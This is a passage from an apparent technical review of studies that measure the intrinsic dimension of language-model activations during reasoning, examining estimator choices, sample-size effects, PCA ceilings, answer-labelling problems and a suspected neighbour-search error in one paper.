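Ma and colleagues use the tight local intrinsic dimension estimator (TLE). Unlike the Levina-Bickel method, it compares a point's neighbours with each other and with their mirror images on the far side of the point, so it gets hundreds of comparisons from 20 neighbours. They call it a two-nearest-neighbour method in one caption but specify 20 neighbours in their methods section. The printed formula also divides by zero when one of the two points in a comparison is the central point, so anyone repeating the study would need to work from the software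 instead.

The questions are unlikely to explain the fall, because *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* used the same section of MMLU and found the usual hump, with last-layer estimates of 13 to 22.

The models are a possible explanation, since no other study in the table includes Qwen or Gemma 3. But a single model can produce very different profiles. Schulte and Rügamer found an early rise in Llama-3.1-8B, while Zhang and colleagues found a dip in its middle layers. The weights were the same, so that difference must come from the text, the choice of tokens or the estimator.

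*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* compared TwoNN, Gride and two versions of maximum likelihood on the same vectors and found that the choice of estimator made little difference to the shape. However, each vector came from the end of a separate question. When the vectors come from many words in running text, the number of neighbours the estimator uses matters more, because it determines whether a token's neighbours are the same word or other words.

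This could explain why Ma and colleagues' profiles start high and Wang and colleagues' start low. In Wang and colleagues' models, every occurrence of a word has the same vector before the first layer, and the occurrences still differ only slightly after it. TwoNN uses only each token's two nearest neighbours, and in a sample of 5,000 tokens both are usually other occurrences of the same word, because most tokens are common words that appear several times. The early estimate then reflects the small variation in a single word's vector across contexts.

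Ma and colleagues instead look for 20 neighbours within a single answer. Few words occur more than 20 times in a 500-token answer, so most neighbours are other words and the early estimate describes the spread of the answer's vocabulary. Osman and colleagues' N/k rule also predicts that neighbours are mostly other words if the 500-token answer has more than about 25 distinct words, which it certainly does. The threshold for Wang and colleagues' sample is about 2,500 distinct words, and the sample probably contains fewer.

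The same rule suggests that the profile could depend on answer length. Common words occur hundreds of times in an answer near Ma and colleagues' 15,000-token limit, so their finding that newer models settle at a low dimension more consistently could partly reflect longer answers.

The disagreement therefore most likely comes from the choice of vectors and the number of neighbours, not the model family. One could test this by collecting both kinds of cloud from a single Qwen model and running both TwoNN and TLE on each. If the profile changed with the cloud or the estimator, the two sets of results would not conflict.

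The choice of vectors also helps explain why Ma and colleagues' final values are low. Each cloud of vectors comes from a single answer, so it contains no variation between questions.

### The dimension of the vocabulary

Ma and colleagues contrast reasoning, which has a low intrinsic dimension, with static embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before the first layer. They report that the intrinsic dimension of these vectors is close to the ambient dimension in all their models, though they plot the values without stating them in the text. They conclude that the models have many dimensions available and that the low dimension appears only during inference.

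A nearest-neighbour estimator should not be able to produce an estimate this high. Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. If the token vectors formed a perfectly round Gaussian cloud in 1,000 dimensions, the Levina-Bickel estimate with 20 neighbours would be only about 200, calculated as in the earlier table of Gaussian clouds. The estimate is so low because even the nearest neighbours are far away in that many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, it would be about 400. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so their estimates should be lower still.

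TLE may behave differently, but its estimates would have to be five to ten times as high for neighbourhoods of the same size. A researcher should run TLE on simulated point clouds with the same number of points and coordinates as the real data before treating an estimate near the ambient dimension as a measure of capacity.

A high estimate would not show that the embeddings form a high-dimensional surface either. An estimator returns a large number whenever a point's neighbours are all about equally far away, which is also true of scattered, unrelated points. Mabrok also found inflated maximum likelihood estimates at the embedding layer and attributed them to the nearly uniform spread of the vectors. This fits the tests by Robinson and colleagues, in which token embeddings did not behave like a manifold.

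Wang and colleagues obtained estimates of 0.19 and 0.18 at the embedding layer. They used tokens from ordinary text, where the same words recur, which gave many points a neighbour at distance zero. They left this layer out of their analysis because repeated vectors violate TwoNN's assumptions. Ma and colleagues instead used each vocabulary entry once. An estimate at the embedding layer can therefore be near zero or very large depending on whether words repeat.

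The contrast between vocabulary and reasoning also compares clouds of very different sizes. For the round cloud in 1,000 dimensions, the Levina-Bickel estimate would be about 120 with 500 vectors and 200 with 256,000. A fairer comparison would be between the static embeddings of the tokens in an answer and the deeper activations of the same tokens. Both clouds would then have the same number of points, and any difference would come from the network's processing. The embedding cloud would still contain exact duplicates, so the researcher would have to keep only one occurrence of each token in both clouds.

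Ma and colleagues go on to use the vocabulary's dimension in a score for the health of a model's reasoning:

H = log(D_world) × V / exp(0.1 × D_stim)

D_world is the dimension of the static embeddings, D_stim is the dimension of the answers' trajectories, and V measures how much the activations in an answer vary. The score's rank correlation with benchmark results is above 0.9 on every benchmark tested. The paper presents this as evidence that good reasoning requires a particular geometry.

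Model size could produce much of this correlation. The formula for V multiplies the squared variation by the width of the vectors:

V = ½ log det(I + (d/T) ZZᵀ)

where d is the width, T is the number of tokens and Z contains the centred activations. Adding coordinates that are always zero would raise V even though the activations had not changed in any meaningful way. Larger models usually have wider vectors, and they usually do better on benchmarks. To show that geometry adds something, the score would have to predict performance better than the number of parameters does, or distinguish between models of the same size.

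The dimension alone is a poor predictor, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, the rank correlation between last-layer dimension and accuracy ranges from −0.80 on film reviews to 0.05 on social science questions among models that beat chance.

### How many independent replications?

More than half of the 28 models belong to the Llama or Pythia families, so a result from all 28 amounts to fewer than 28 independent replications. The Pythia models differ in size, but they all learned from the same text in the same order. If that text produces a particular profile, every Pythia model will have it, and testing more of them won't show whether models trained on other text have it too.

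A standard formula shows how quickly the evidence shrinks. If the estimates for n models have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Six Llama models with a correlation of 0.8 would count as 1.2 models. No study in the table reports this correlation, so 0.8 is only an illustration.

Mabrok's results suggest that each model family has its own typical dimension. The peak dimension is lowest in GPT-2, higher in OPT and highest in Pythia, for both small and large models and with both estimators. This is weak evidence, because with three families the small and large models would rank in the same order by chance one time in six. But we would expect this pattern if a family's shared training affects its dimension.

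Three of the four families that Ma and colleagues count are Qwen models. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are successive generations from one developer, and the R1-distilled models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Only Gemma 3 is not based on Qwen. Wang and colleagues' two models share a developer, an architecture and training data, so their similar profiles show that the result is stable across two sizes of one design.

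Different model families also have much in common, since most developers train on large amounts of web text and nearly all the models in these studies are transformers that predict the next token. The protein and image models learned from no text, so they are the best evidence that the rise and fall does not depend on a particular body of text. But they are also transformers, and their profiles differ from those of language models in where they peak and what happens after the peak.

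Differences within a family are more informative than similarities, because shared training should make the models alike. The gap between the two versions of Llama 3 8B on film reviews must come from the instruction tuning or from how each version processes the prompt, because both versions have the same architecture, vocabulary and original training text.

A better test of agreement would use one model from each of several developers, matched in size and in whether they have had instruction tuning. Researchers would give every model the same passages and record the residual stream at the same points in the text. Because tokenisers split words differently, they would have to choose those points by character position, for example at the end of every tenth sentence. They would then run the same estimators on equal numbers of vectors and repeat the procedure with new passages. Comparing the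 spread between models with the spread between sets of passages would show how much the estimate depends on the model and how much of the variation is noise.

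## Do estimates agree across kinds of task?

Anderson finds that estimates of intrinsic dimension stay between about 15 and 25 across law, science, code and mathematics, while counts of linear dimensions range from 92 to 501, and concludes that all reasoning shares a low-dimensional core. The evidence for this core is weak, because text that involves no reasoning gives similar estimates and the estimator can return similar numbers for very different point clouds.

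### Four domains in two Llama models

Anderson gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the same problems in maths, law, science and code. The maths problems came from GSM8K, and the law task was to sort US Supreme Court opinions into 14 areas, such as criminal procedure. The science questions came from GPQA, an expert-level benchmark, and the code tasks came from HumanEval, where a model completes a function from its description. The models always picked the most probable next token and wrote at most 512 tokens per answer. Anderson then ran each prompt and answer through the model again and stored the final-layer activations, which gave more than 25,000 trajectories.

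Both dimensions describe the starting points, which are the activations at the last token of each prompt. The linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, and the intrinsic dimension is the median Levina-Bickel estimate, with k = 10, over a random subsample. To measure alignment, Anderson takes the vector from the first activation of each trajectory to the last, and averages the cosine similarity between these vectors and their mean. An alignment of 1 means that every answer moves the activations in the same direction. The global-to-local ratio divides the linear dimension of the starting points by that of a typical single trajectory.

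Each pair of values in the table lists the 8B model first and the 70B model second. The last column is the linear dimension divided by the ratio.

| Domain | Problems | Linear dimension | Alignment | Global-to-local ratio | Linear dimension of one trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501, 274 | 0.72, 0.94 | 9.82, 0.98 | 51, about 280 |
| Science | 500 | 237, 235 | Rises by 0.15 | 4.65, 1.03 | 51, about 228 |
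| Code | 164 | 115, 92 | 0.46, 0.63 | 1.12, 1.10 | About 103, about 84 |
| Maths | 7,473 | 501, 501 | 0.96, 0.95 | 9.82, 9.82 | 51, 51 |

The intrinsic dimension varies much less. Anderson reports a range of 20 to 25 in some passages and 15 to 25 in another, and shows the eight separate estimates only on a normalised heat map.

Anderson interprets the table as three "phases" of reasoning. Law "crystallizes" in the larger model, where its linear dimension falls by 45% and its answers align. Science and maths stay "liquid", with almost no change in linear dimension. Code forms a "lattice" of separate strategies. The evidence for the lattice is that code's silhouette score rises from 0.13 to 0.42, while its best number of clusters rises from two to five. A silhouette score is near 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

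### What the linear counts reflect

The estimated number of linear dimensions rises with sample size across the domains. Code has the fewest problems and the lowest counts, followed by science, law and maths. With 164 problems, code could not have more than 163 linear dimensions. By Chun and colleagues' approximation, if every domain had a true participation ratio of 300, the estimates would be about 106 for 164 problems, 188 for 500 and 283 for 5,000. Anderson lists dataset size among the possible confounds. Repeating the count with 164 problems from every domain would remove this confound.

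The number 501 is also suspicious because it appears three times, in two domains and both models. The software probably computed only 500 components. Code for this count often finds how many components fall short of 95% and adds one, so it returns 501 whenever 500 components are not enough. The software seems to have stopped at 50 components for single trajectories, where four of the eight counts are 51. If so, 501 means "more than 500" and 51 means "more than 50".

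Maths could then have 600 dimensions in one model and 1,500 in the other, so nothing would support the claim that its dimension count does not change with scale. The earlier count of about 51 for science trajectories would be only a lower limit. The count for law would still fall by at least 45%.

A ceiling would also undermine Anderson's claim that the larger model "untangles" legal reasoning, which rests on the ratio falling from 9.82 to 0.98. Most of that fall comes from the count for a single trajectory, which rises from 51 to about 280. The ratio for science falls in the same way even though the linear dimension of its starting points hardly changes. Anderson's discussion also gives the ratio for law in the 8B model as about 1.1 instead of 9.82, and from that value the ratio would hardly fall. The ratio compares two different clouds, variation between problems and variation along an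 answer, so a ratio of 1 does not show that either one is flat.

The fall in linear dimension for law may not be due to model size. The smaller model is Llama 3, which accepts about 8,000 tokens, and the larger is Llama 3.1, which accepts about 128,000. Supreme Court opinions can be very long, and if Anderson had to shorten some of them for the smaller model, the two models did not read the same text.

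Anderson also trained a small network to predict a trajectory's last activation from its earliest ones. A decoder that read the answer from this prediction was right 63.6% of the time on a legal task, 10 percentage points above the baselines. Anderson takes this as evidence that crystallized reasoning has a predictable endpoint. But the trajectories came from the 8B model, and Anderson reports that legal reasoning had not crystallized in that model.

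### Is there a common core?

Neither ceiling applies to the intrinsic estimates, but they describe the activations just before the model starts its answer. Every prompt ends with the same chat marker, and the model computes the first token of its answer from the final-layer activation at that position. Many step-by-step answers begin in similar ways whatever the subject, which could explain why the four domains have similar estimates.

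Estimates in this range are also common when the task doesn't involve reasoning. Mabrok's TwoNN estimates for Wikipedia text peak at about 20, and Valeriani and colleagues' estimates for protein sequences peak between 20 and 32. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports 5 to 38 for tasks that include sorting news stories by topic and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It suggests that all the networks it tests compress language into a similar number of dimensions. Anderson's result would then reflect a shared property of language-model activations, although a range of 5 to 38 is too wide to support a constant near 20.

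Another possibility is that the estimator responds only weakly to differences in dimension. The table gives approximate results for round Gaussian clouds, with Anderson's choice of k = 10 and the median over points. They come from the same kind of calculation as for the earlier clouds.

| True dimension | 164 points | 500 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| 50 | 24 | 27 | 32 |
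| 100 | 36 | 41 | 50 |

A 50-dimensional cloud of 164 code problems and a 35-dimensional cloud of 5,000 legal opinions would both give an estimated dimension of about 25. An estimate between 15 and 25 could come from a round cloud with 17 to just over 50 dimensions, depending on the sample size.

The wide range of linear counts does not rule this explanation out, because two datasets can have very different linear counts and nearly the same Levina-Bickel estimate. Suppose two flat Gaussian clouds have 5,000 points each, and in both, ten strong directions share 80% of the variance equally. The remaining 20% is spread evenly over 120 weak directions in one cloud and 650 in the other. Reaching 95% of the variance takes 100 components in the first cloud and about 500 in the second, close to Anderson's lowest and highest counts. Yet the Levina-Bickel estimates are about 23 and 24. In both clouds,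 the weak directions add nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so the ratios between distances, on which the estimate depends, are similar.

Finding the same dimension in every domain would not show that the domains share a common core, even if the estimates were exact. Two surfaces can both have 20 dimensions and share no directions. A 4,096-dimensional space can contain 204 flat 20-dimensional subspaces, all at right angles to one another.

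### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A useful comparison would use the same model, layer, token position and number of prompts for every group. Some groups would require reasoning, while others, such as requests to copy a passage or name a capital city, would not. The researcher would also repeat the earlier check against a simulated flat cloud for each group. The three explanations predict different results of this comparison.

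| Explanation | Prompts without reasoning | Simulated flat clouds |
|---|---|---|
| A core specific to reasoning | Different estimate | Higher estimate |
| A shared property of activations | Same estimate | Higher estimate |
| An estimator that responds weakly | Same estimate | Same estimate |

If the estimates did depend on reasoning, a researcher could then check whether the domains use the same directions by measuring how much of the variance in maths the 20 leading principal components from law explain. Twenty random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would explain about 0.5%. A much higher share would show overlap, but the researcher would have to run the same check on the prompts without reasoning, because all of a model's activations may vary along a few common directions.

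*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* compares dimension estimates for maths problems and general text in Qwen3-32B, using 4,407 solved GSM8K problems and 3,045 WikiText passages. It measures dimension as the number of components that explain 80% of the variance in the model's next-token scores. It also estimates the dimension for GSM8K when the model is told to output only the answer. The GSM8K estimates with and without written reasoning are closer to each other than to the WikiText estimate, which suggests that the estimate depends more on the kind of question than on the chain of thought. However, GSM8K covers a much narrower range of topics than Wikipedia, and that alone could explain the difference between the two datasets.

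*Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) uses a broader set of texts, with 24 each from mathematics, argumentative philosophy, history and short stories, all cut to 300 sentences. It tests whether the mathematics and philosophy texts have lower total persistence than the others. Total persistence measures how strongly clusters and loops stand out in a point cloud, not its dimension. The same texts would make a good baseline for dimension estimates, because they are the same length and include two kinds of reasoning and two kinds of narrative.

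Comparisons across tasks also need to control for format. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with multiple-choice questions in every subject. In a reasoning model, its measure of how activations change separates correct from incorrect answers much more clearly in maths and physics than in law and history. In a model without reasoning training, the measure differs only slightly between correct and incorrect answers in every subject. The kind of task can therefore affect activations even when the format stays the same, although this measure does not estimate dimension either.

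### The same logic in different words

Anderson's domains differ in vocabulary, length and format as well as in reasoning. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, try to separate logic from wording. They used GPT-5 to create 30 logical templates of 8 to 16 steps each, and to rewrite each template for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. An argument about the weather and one about network security could then follow the same deductions in the same order. The full set has 2,430 sequences.

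The models read these arguments without writing any of their own. After each step, Zhou and colleagues average the final-layer activations over the tokens of that step, which the model has processed along with all the earlier steps. This gives one point per step. They then compare three properties of the resulting paths:

- Position is the point itself.
- Velocity is the difference between one point and the next.
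- Curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three points on the path. It is zero when the points lie on a straight line.

The comparison uses cosine similarity for positions and velocities, and correlation for curvatures. The table shows the averages for Qwen3 0.6B, including those for a control in which the steps were shuffled before being given to the model.

| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
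|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, steps shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The position of a model's reasoning path depends mostly on language, but paths for arguments with the same logic bend at similar steps. The pattern also appears in four other Qwen models and in LLaMA3 8B, where the curvatures of paths with the same logic have a correlation of 0.58. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the velocity of a model's reasoning, and suggest that the pattern may be universal.

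The effect on velocity is small, since a cosine similarity of 0.17 corresponds to an angle of about 80 degrees. The curvature result is stronger, but similar sentence forms may explain it more simply than shared logic. Rewrites of one template probably keep the form of each sentence as well as its logic, so the fourth step might be a short assumption in every version and the fifth a long conditional. Sentence length and form affect how far the average activation moves, and therefore the curvature. Shuffling the steps would destroy this match too, so the control can't distinguish the two explanations. A better control would keep the sentence forms but replace the valid deductions with invalid ones.

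None of this estimates a dimension. Zhou and colleagues take from earlier work the idea that representations lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and their three measures would work just as well for paths that spread through hundreds of dimensions. They also assume that each path is a smooth curve, and acknowledge that no experiment can rigorously verify this because text comes in discrete steps. A smooth curve can pass through any finite sequence of distinct points. Anderson's finding that successive token-level steps partly reverse each other does not directly contradict the smoothness assumption, because averaging over a whole sentence removes much of that movement.

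Other work limits how far the result extends. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) objects that Zhou and colleagues rely on idealised logical structures instead of the noisier text that models usually handle. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) uses their curvature measure to compare arguments at depths from 6 to 11. Similarity stays high in BERT, which reads text in both directions, but drifts in a Qwen model, which reads only from left to right. A path that is consistent across topics may therefore not stay consistent as arguments get deeper.

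*Beyond Scalars* (2026) also finds differences between kinds of task. The curvature of reasoning falls in a narrow range for structured problems and has a long tail for open-ended ones. Structured reasoning moves in sudden jumps, while open-ended reasoning drifts steadily.

### Pooling several tasks

If tasks occupy separate manifolds, the estimate for a pooled dataset depends on how the estimator combines them. Suppose half the activations lie on a 5-dimensional surface and half on a 40-dimensional one, far enough apart that every point's nearest neighbours are on its own surface. Points on a d-dimensional surface have an average log distance ratio of 1/d, so the pooled TwoNN estimate is

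d = 1 / (0.5/5 + 0.5/40) ≈ 8.9

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which is always closer to the low dimensions than an ordinary average of the points' dimensions, here 22.5. The median, which Anderson uses, is unstable here. With k = 10, it would rise from about 7 to about 30 if the share of points on the 5-dimensional surface fell from 60% to 40%. None of these values matches the dimension of either surface.

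A small task can also have almost no effect on a pooled estimate. HumanEval, the code benchmark, makes up just over 1% of Anderson's problems. If code had 60 dimensions and the other three domains had 20 each, the pooled TwoNN estimate would be 20.2. Anderson avoids this by estimating each domain separately, but a single domain can also contain separate groups. The 70B model's code activations form five clusters of about 33 problems each, so a point's ten nearest neighbours make up almost a third of its cluster.

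Pooling tasks raises the estimated dimension when their surfaces are close together. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional, but a stack of sheets looks three-dimensional if a point's nearest neighbours include points on the sheets above and below. In the same way, activations from similar types of question could lie so close together that the pooled set seems to have more dimensions than any one type.

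Pooling can also raise or lower the PCA estimate. If a 5-dimensional flat cloud and a 40-dimensional one have no directions in common, the pooled data span 45 dimensions, or 46 if the line between their centres lies outside their combined span. But if the centres are far enough apart, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance falls to one.

Ma and colleagues found that the estimated dimension rose as they added types of question. If they pooled activations across types, some of this rise could come from sample size, which normally grows with each added task and can raise a nearest-neighbour estimate without any new structure. The rise was slower in models whose vocabulary vectors have a higher estimated dimension, and they concluded that such models can handle varied questions without using many extra dimensions. Keeping the total number of points fixed while adding question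 types would remove the effect of sample size. Counting how many of each point's neighbours come from a different question type would then show whether the surfaces for each type are separate or close enough to mix.

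## Correct and incorrect reasoning, in text and with images

If a reasoning manifold is related to reasoning, activations should differ between correct and incorrect answers. Li and colleagues test this on seven text and image benchmarks and report that incorrect answers lie further from the manifold than correct ones. The methods used to score answers and count neighbours could explain most of this result on the text benchmarks. The image benchmarks give better evidence, but other studies do not show that a lower dimension goes with better reasoning.

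### How REMA measures a mistake

REMA, the method of Li and colleagues, represents the manifold by the averaged activations of correct answers, with one vector per answer at each layer. For each incorrect answer, it finds the five nearest correct answers and averages their distances. It does the same for each correct answer, leaving out the answer itself, to get a baseline. A relative gap of 27% would mean that incorrect answers are 27% further from their neighbours than correct ones are.

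The method also looks for the layer where an answer goes wrong. At layer l, let μ(l) and σ(l) be the mean and standard deviation of the baseline distances. An incorrect answer with distance D(l) diverges at the first layer where

D(l) > μ(l) + 2σ(l)

Three of the benchmarks are text only: GSM8K, MATH (a set of 500 competition problems) and GPQA. The other four pair each question with an image. VQAv2 asks general questions about photographs, SNLI-VE asks whether a photograph supports or contradicts a sentence, AI2D uses school science diagrams, and MathVista poses maths problems about figures. The models have 3 to 90 billion parameters and come from four families: Qwen3, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision is fine-tuned from Qwen2, so three of the four families descend from Qwen models. Even for questions with images, Li and colleagues record only the language part of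 the model, while it writes its answer.

### Low dimensions and unequal distances

Li and colleagues run TwoNN separately on the correct and incorrect answers and plot the results for four model-benchmark pairs. Both groups have a dimension far below the length of the vectors, which is 2,048 or 4,096 in their examples. They find no common trend across model families or tasks in how the dimension changes with depth or in which group's dimension is higher. They suggest that each model-task combination has its own "reasoning fingerprint".

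A dimension estimate far below the number of dimensions in the vectors is weak evidence of a manifold, because a cloud with no structure would also give a low estimate. Qwen3-4B gives 87 correct answers on MATH, and 87 points from a perfectly round cloud in 4,096 dimensions would give a TwoNN estimate of only about 300.

The plots don't give numerical values, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the dimension. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA, they discarded half the answers and measured the distances again. On a D-dimensional surface, halving the number of points multiplies the distance to the nearest ones by 2^(1/D). The distances from incorrect answers to correct ones grew by 5 to 9%, depending on the layer, which corresponds to 8 to 14 dimensions. There were only 118 correct answers before the halving, so the true dimension could be considerably higher.

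The table gives distances for eight of the 27 combinations in the main results. The number of correct answers is the accuracy multiplied by the number of questions in the benchmark. Distances are averages over all layers, and only the gaps are comparable between models, because activation vectors are much longer in some models than in others.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Correct answers | Distance, incorrect | Distance, correct | Gap |
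|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA | 26.4% | 118 | 37.31 | 29.40 | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 22.3% | 294 | 33.38 | 25.16 | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | MATH | 17.4% | 87 | 41.58 | 30.22 | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | GSM8K | 12.2% | 161 | 6.92 | 4.90 | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | AI2D (images) | 71.2% | 2,199 | 5.66 | 4.52 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | MathVista (images) | 36.9% | 369 | 7.06 | 4.85 | 46% |
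| Llama 3.2 11B | SNLI-VE (images) | 76.6% | 1,532 | 1.45 | 0.91 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | VQAv2 (images) | 66.4% | 1,328 | 40.94 | 23.73 | 73% |

The gap is positive in all 27 combinations. It is also positive in the larger models Li and colleagues tested, at 64% for the 90-billion-parameter Llama on SNLI-VE and 79% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

The averages over layers mostly reflect the network's last layers. In Qwen3-4B on GPQA, the distance from incorrect answers grows from 1.85 at the first layer to 177 at the last, so the last six of the 36 layers contribute more than half of the average.

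Li and colleagues also tried other ways of turning an answer into one vector. The t-statistic, which measures how clearly two groups differ, was larger when they averaged over tokens than when they used the last token (58.9 against 48.8 for the 11-billion-parameter Llama on SNLI-VE, and 10.8 against 8.3 for Qwen3-4B on GPQA). They attribute the last token's weaker result to its role in predicting the next token, for which the model may have discarded earlier parts of the reasoning. On GPQA, however, the last token gave the larger relative gap, 37% against 27%, so averaging made the separation more statistically certain but not larger.

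### What counts as an error

Li and colleagues accept an answer only if its final text matches the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. By this rule, Qwen3-4B solves 17.4% of the MATH problems. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports 97.0% for Qwen3-4B on the 500-problem version of MATH with extended reasoning before the answer, and 84.8% without it. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026), from a different group, reports 90.9% for the model.

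The GSM8K score of 22.3% is just as hard to reconcile with other results. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B averages 84.1% across languages on easy maths problems, many of them translated from GSM8K. There is a similar discrepancy for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which builds on Llama 3.1. It scores 12.2% on GSM8K and 11.8% on MATH under exact matching, while Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) measured 86.0% and 47.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*.

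One explanation is that most of the "errors" are correct answers in a different format, such as a full sentence when the reference answer is just a number. If Qwen3-4B did solve 84.8% of the MATH problems, more than 80% of the answers that REMA treats as errors would be correct. Model size also makes little difference to the MATH scores, as one would expect if they depended more on format than on ability. Qwen2.5-VL scores 11.4% with 3 billion parameters and 16.2% with 72 billion.

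Alternatively, the models may have answered without writing out any reasoning. If so, the labels would be right, but the activations would not come from a chain of thought. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 4B scored 14.9% on GSM8K when trained to give only the answer and 67.5% when trained to write a chain of thought first. The smaller models in REMA scored 10 to 22% on GSM8K, close to the answer-only score. Reading a few dozen of the answers marked as errors would settle which explanation is right.

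GPQA has a different problem. The smaller models score between 20.6% and 26.4% on its four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. Most of their correct answers could be lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect activations to differ between lucky and unlucky guesses.

These labels also affect a second test. Li and colleagues trained a classifier at each layer to tell correct from incorrect answers and report accuracy far above chance. On MATH, a classifier that called every Qwen3-4B answer incorrect would be right 82.6% of the time. Even a classifier that beat this figure might have learned to recognise a format. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can misclassify nearly correct reasoning, but a mismatch this large affects most of the sample.

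The image benchmarks are less exposed to this problem, because their answers are often a single word or option, and the models' scores, from 37 to 98%, look plausible. But an average over an answer of one or two tokens describes very little written reasoning and depends heavily on which word the model chose. On VQAv2, which has the largest gaps, correct answers probably include many repeats of common words such as "yes" and "no", while errors include more unusual words. An unusual word would then be far from any correct answer because few correct answers use it. Comparing each error only with correct answers that use the same word would remove this effect.

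### The gap disappears after the fifth neighbour

Li and colleagues repeated the measurement for Qwen3-4B on GPQA with 10, 15 and 20 neighbours to check that their choice of five did not matter. The column labels in the printed table are swapped. The values under "correct" average 37.31 over the 36 layers and those under "error" average 29.40, exactly the reverse of the main results.

The mix-up also affected an interpretation. The same values appear, again with the labels reversed, in the experiment that discarded some of the answers. Li and colleagues treat the reversed order as a finding and propose, contrary to the main results, that correct reasoning on GPQA explores a wider space while incorrect reasoning collapses into a compact region.

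With the labels corrected, the average gap over all 36 layers is 27% for five neighbours, 11% for ten, 7% for fifteen and 5% for twenty. At twenty neighbours, no layer has a gap above 6%, and the first layer has no gap. The average gap shrinks by four fifths between five and twenty neighbours, although Li and colleagues conclude that their result is not very sensitive to the number of neighbours.

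From the published averages, we can also calculate the average distance to each successive group of five neighbours. If the first five neighbours have an average distance of a and the first ten have an average of b, then neighbours six to ten have an average of 2b − a. Averaging each group's distances over layers gives the following results.

| Neighbours | Distance from incorrect answers | Distance from correct answers |
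|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 37.3 | 29.4 |
| 6th to 10th | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 11th to 15th | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| 16th to 20th | 46.4 | 46.6 |

Correct and incorrect answers are equally far from their sixth and later neighbours among the correct answers. They differ only in their distances to the first five, which are oddly short for correct answers compared with the distances to the next five.

A common programming mistake would produce this pattern. When software searches for a point's neighbours in a set that contains the point, it returns the point itself first, at distance zero. If the program kept that zero, its five "neighbours" would include only four real ones. The total distance for a correct answer is 5 × 29.4 = 147, which divided by four gives 36.8, almost the same as the 37.3 for incorrect answers. The mistake alone would create gaps of 25%, 11%, 7% and 5% for the four neighbour counts,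 close to the published gaps.

Li and colleagues write that they excluded each answer from its own neighbours. Readers could check this in the code, which the team planned to release once a venue accepted the paper. Real structure could also produce the pattern if almost every correct answer were nearly identical to another correct answer, but it is hard to see why GPQA questions would come in such pairs.

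If the mistake is present, it affects every result in the main table, since all of them use five neighbours. It would inflate each ratio of distances by a factor of at least 5/4. Correcting it would reduce the average gap from 28% to 2% or less on the text benchmarks, and from 48% to at most 19% on the image benchmarks. VQAv2 would still have the largest gaps, up to 38%, while AI2D would have almost none for two of the three models. The t-statistics would also fall.

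### Do harder tasks produce larger gaps?

Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.598 between accuracy and the relative gap, but they describe it as negative. They infer that errors fall further from the manifold on harder tasks, perhaps because the manifold is narrower for those tasks. But recomputing the correlation from the 27 published pairs gives +0.598, so the gap tends to be larger where models are more accurate.

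Even this positive correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between text and image benchmarks. Within either group, a model's accuracy is nearly uncorrelated with the gap, at about +0.1 among the 15 text results and about −0.1 among the 12 image results.

Sample size could explain part of the difference between the groups. The median number of correct answers is about 100 on the text benchmarks and about 1,500 on the image ones. With more correct answers, each has closer neighbours, so the baseline distance b shrinks. If errors sit a fixed distance s off the manifold, at right angles to it, an error is about √(b² + s²) from its neighbours, and the relative gap grows as b shrinks. On a 10-dimensional manifold, 14 times as many correct answers would reduce b by 23%, and a gap of 28% would become 44% with no change in the model's errors. Using the same number of correct answers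 for every benchmark would remove this effect.

### Where the reasoning goes off track

The rule for locating divergence finds no divergence layer for most errors. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, Li and colleagues find one for 115 of about 818 errors on AI2D and 111 of about 442 on MathVista. The other errors stay within two standard deviations of the baseline at every layer.

Where errors diverge also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of one standard deviation instead of two, 331 AI2D errors and 244 MathVista errors diverge. Divergence on AI2D is most common in the first eight layers under both thresholds, while on MathVista it is most common in the first eight layers at one standard deviation and in layers 24 to 31 at two. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that small deviations begin early and severe ones appear late.

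Divergence in the first few layers is unlikely to mark a reasoning mistake and may instead reflect vocabulary, format or length. In those layers, an activation still depends mainly on its own token, so the average over an answer captures little beyond which words the answer contains. The rule also needs a false-alarm rate. If baseline distances followed a normal distribution, about 2% of correct answers would exceed the threshold at any one layer, and more would exceed it in at least one of the 36 layers. Incorrect answers would be evidence of divergence only if they exceeded the threshold more often than correct answers do.

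### Does dimension track success?

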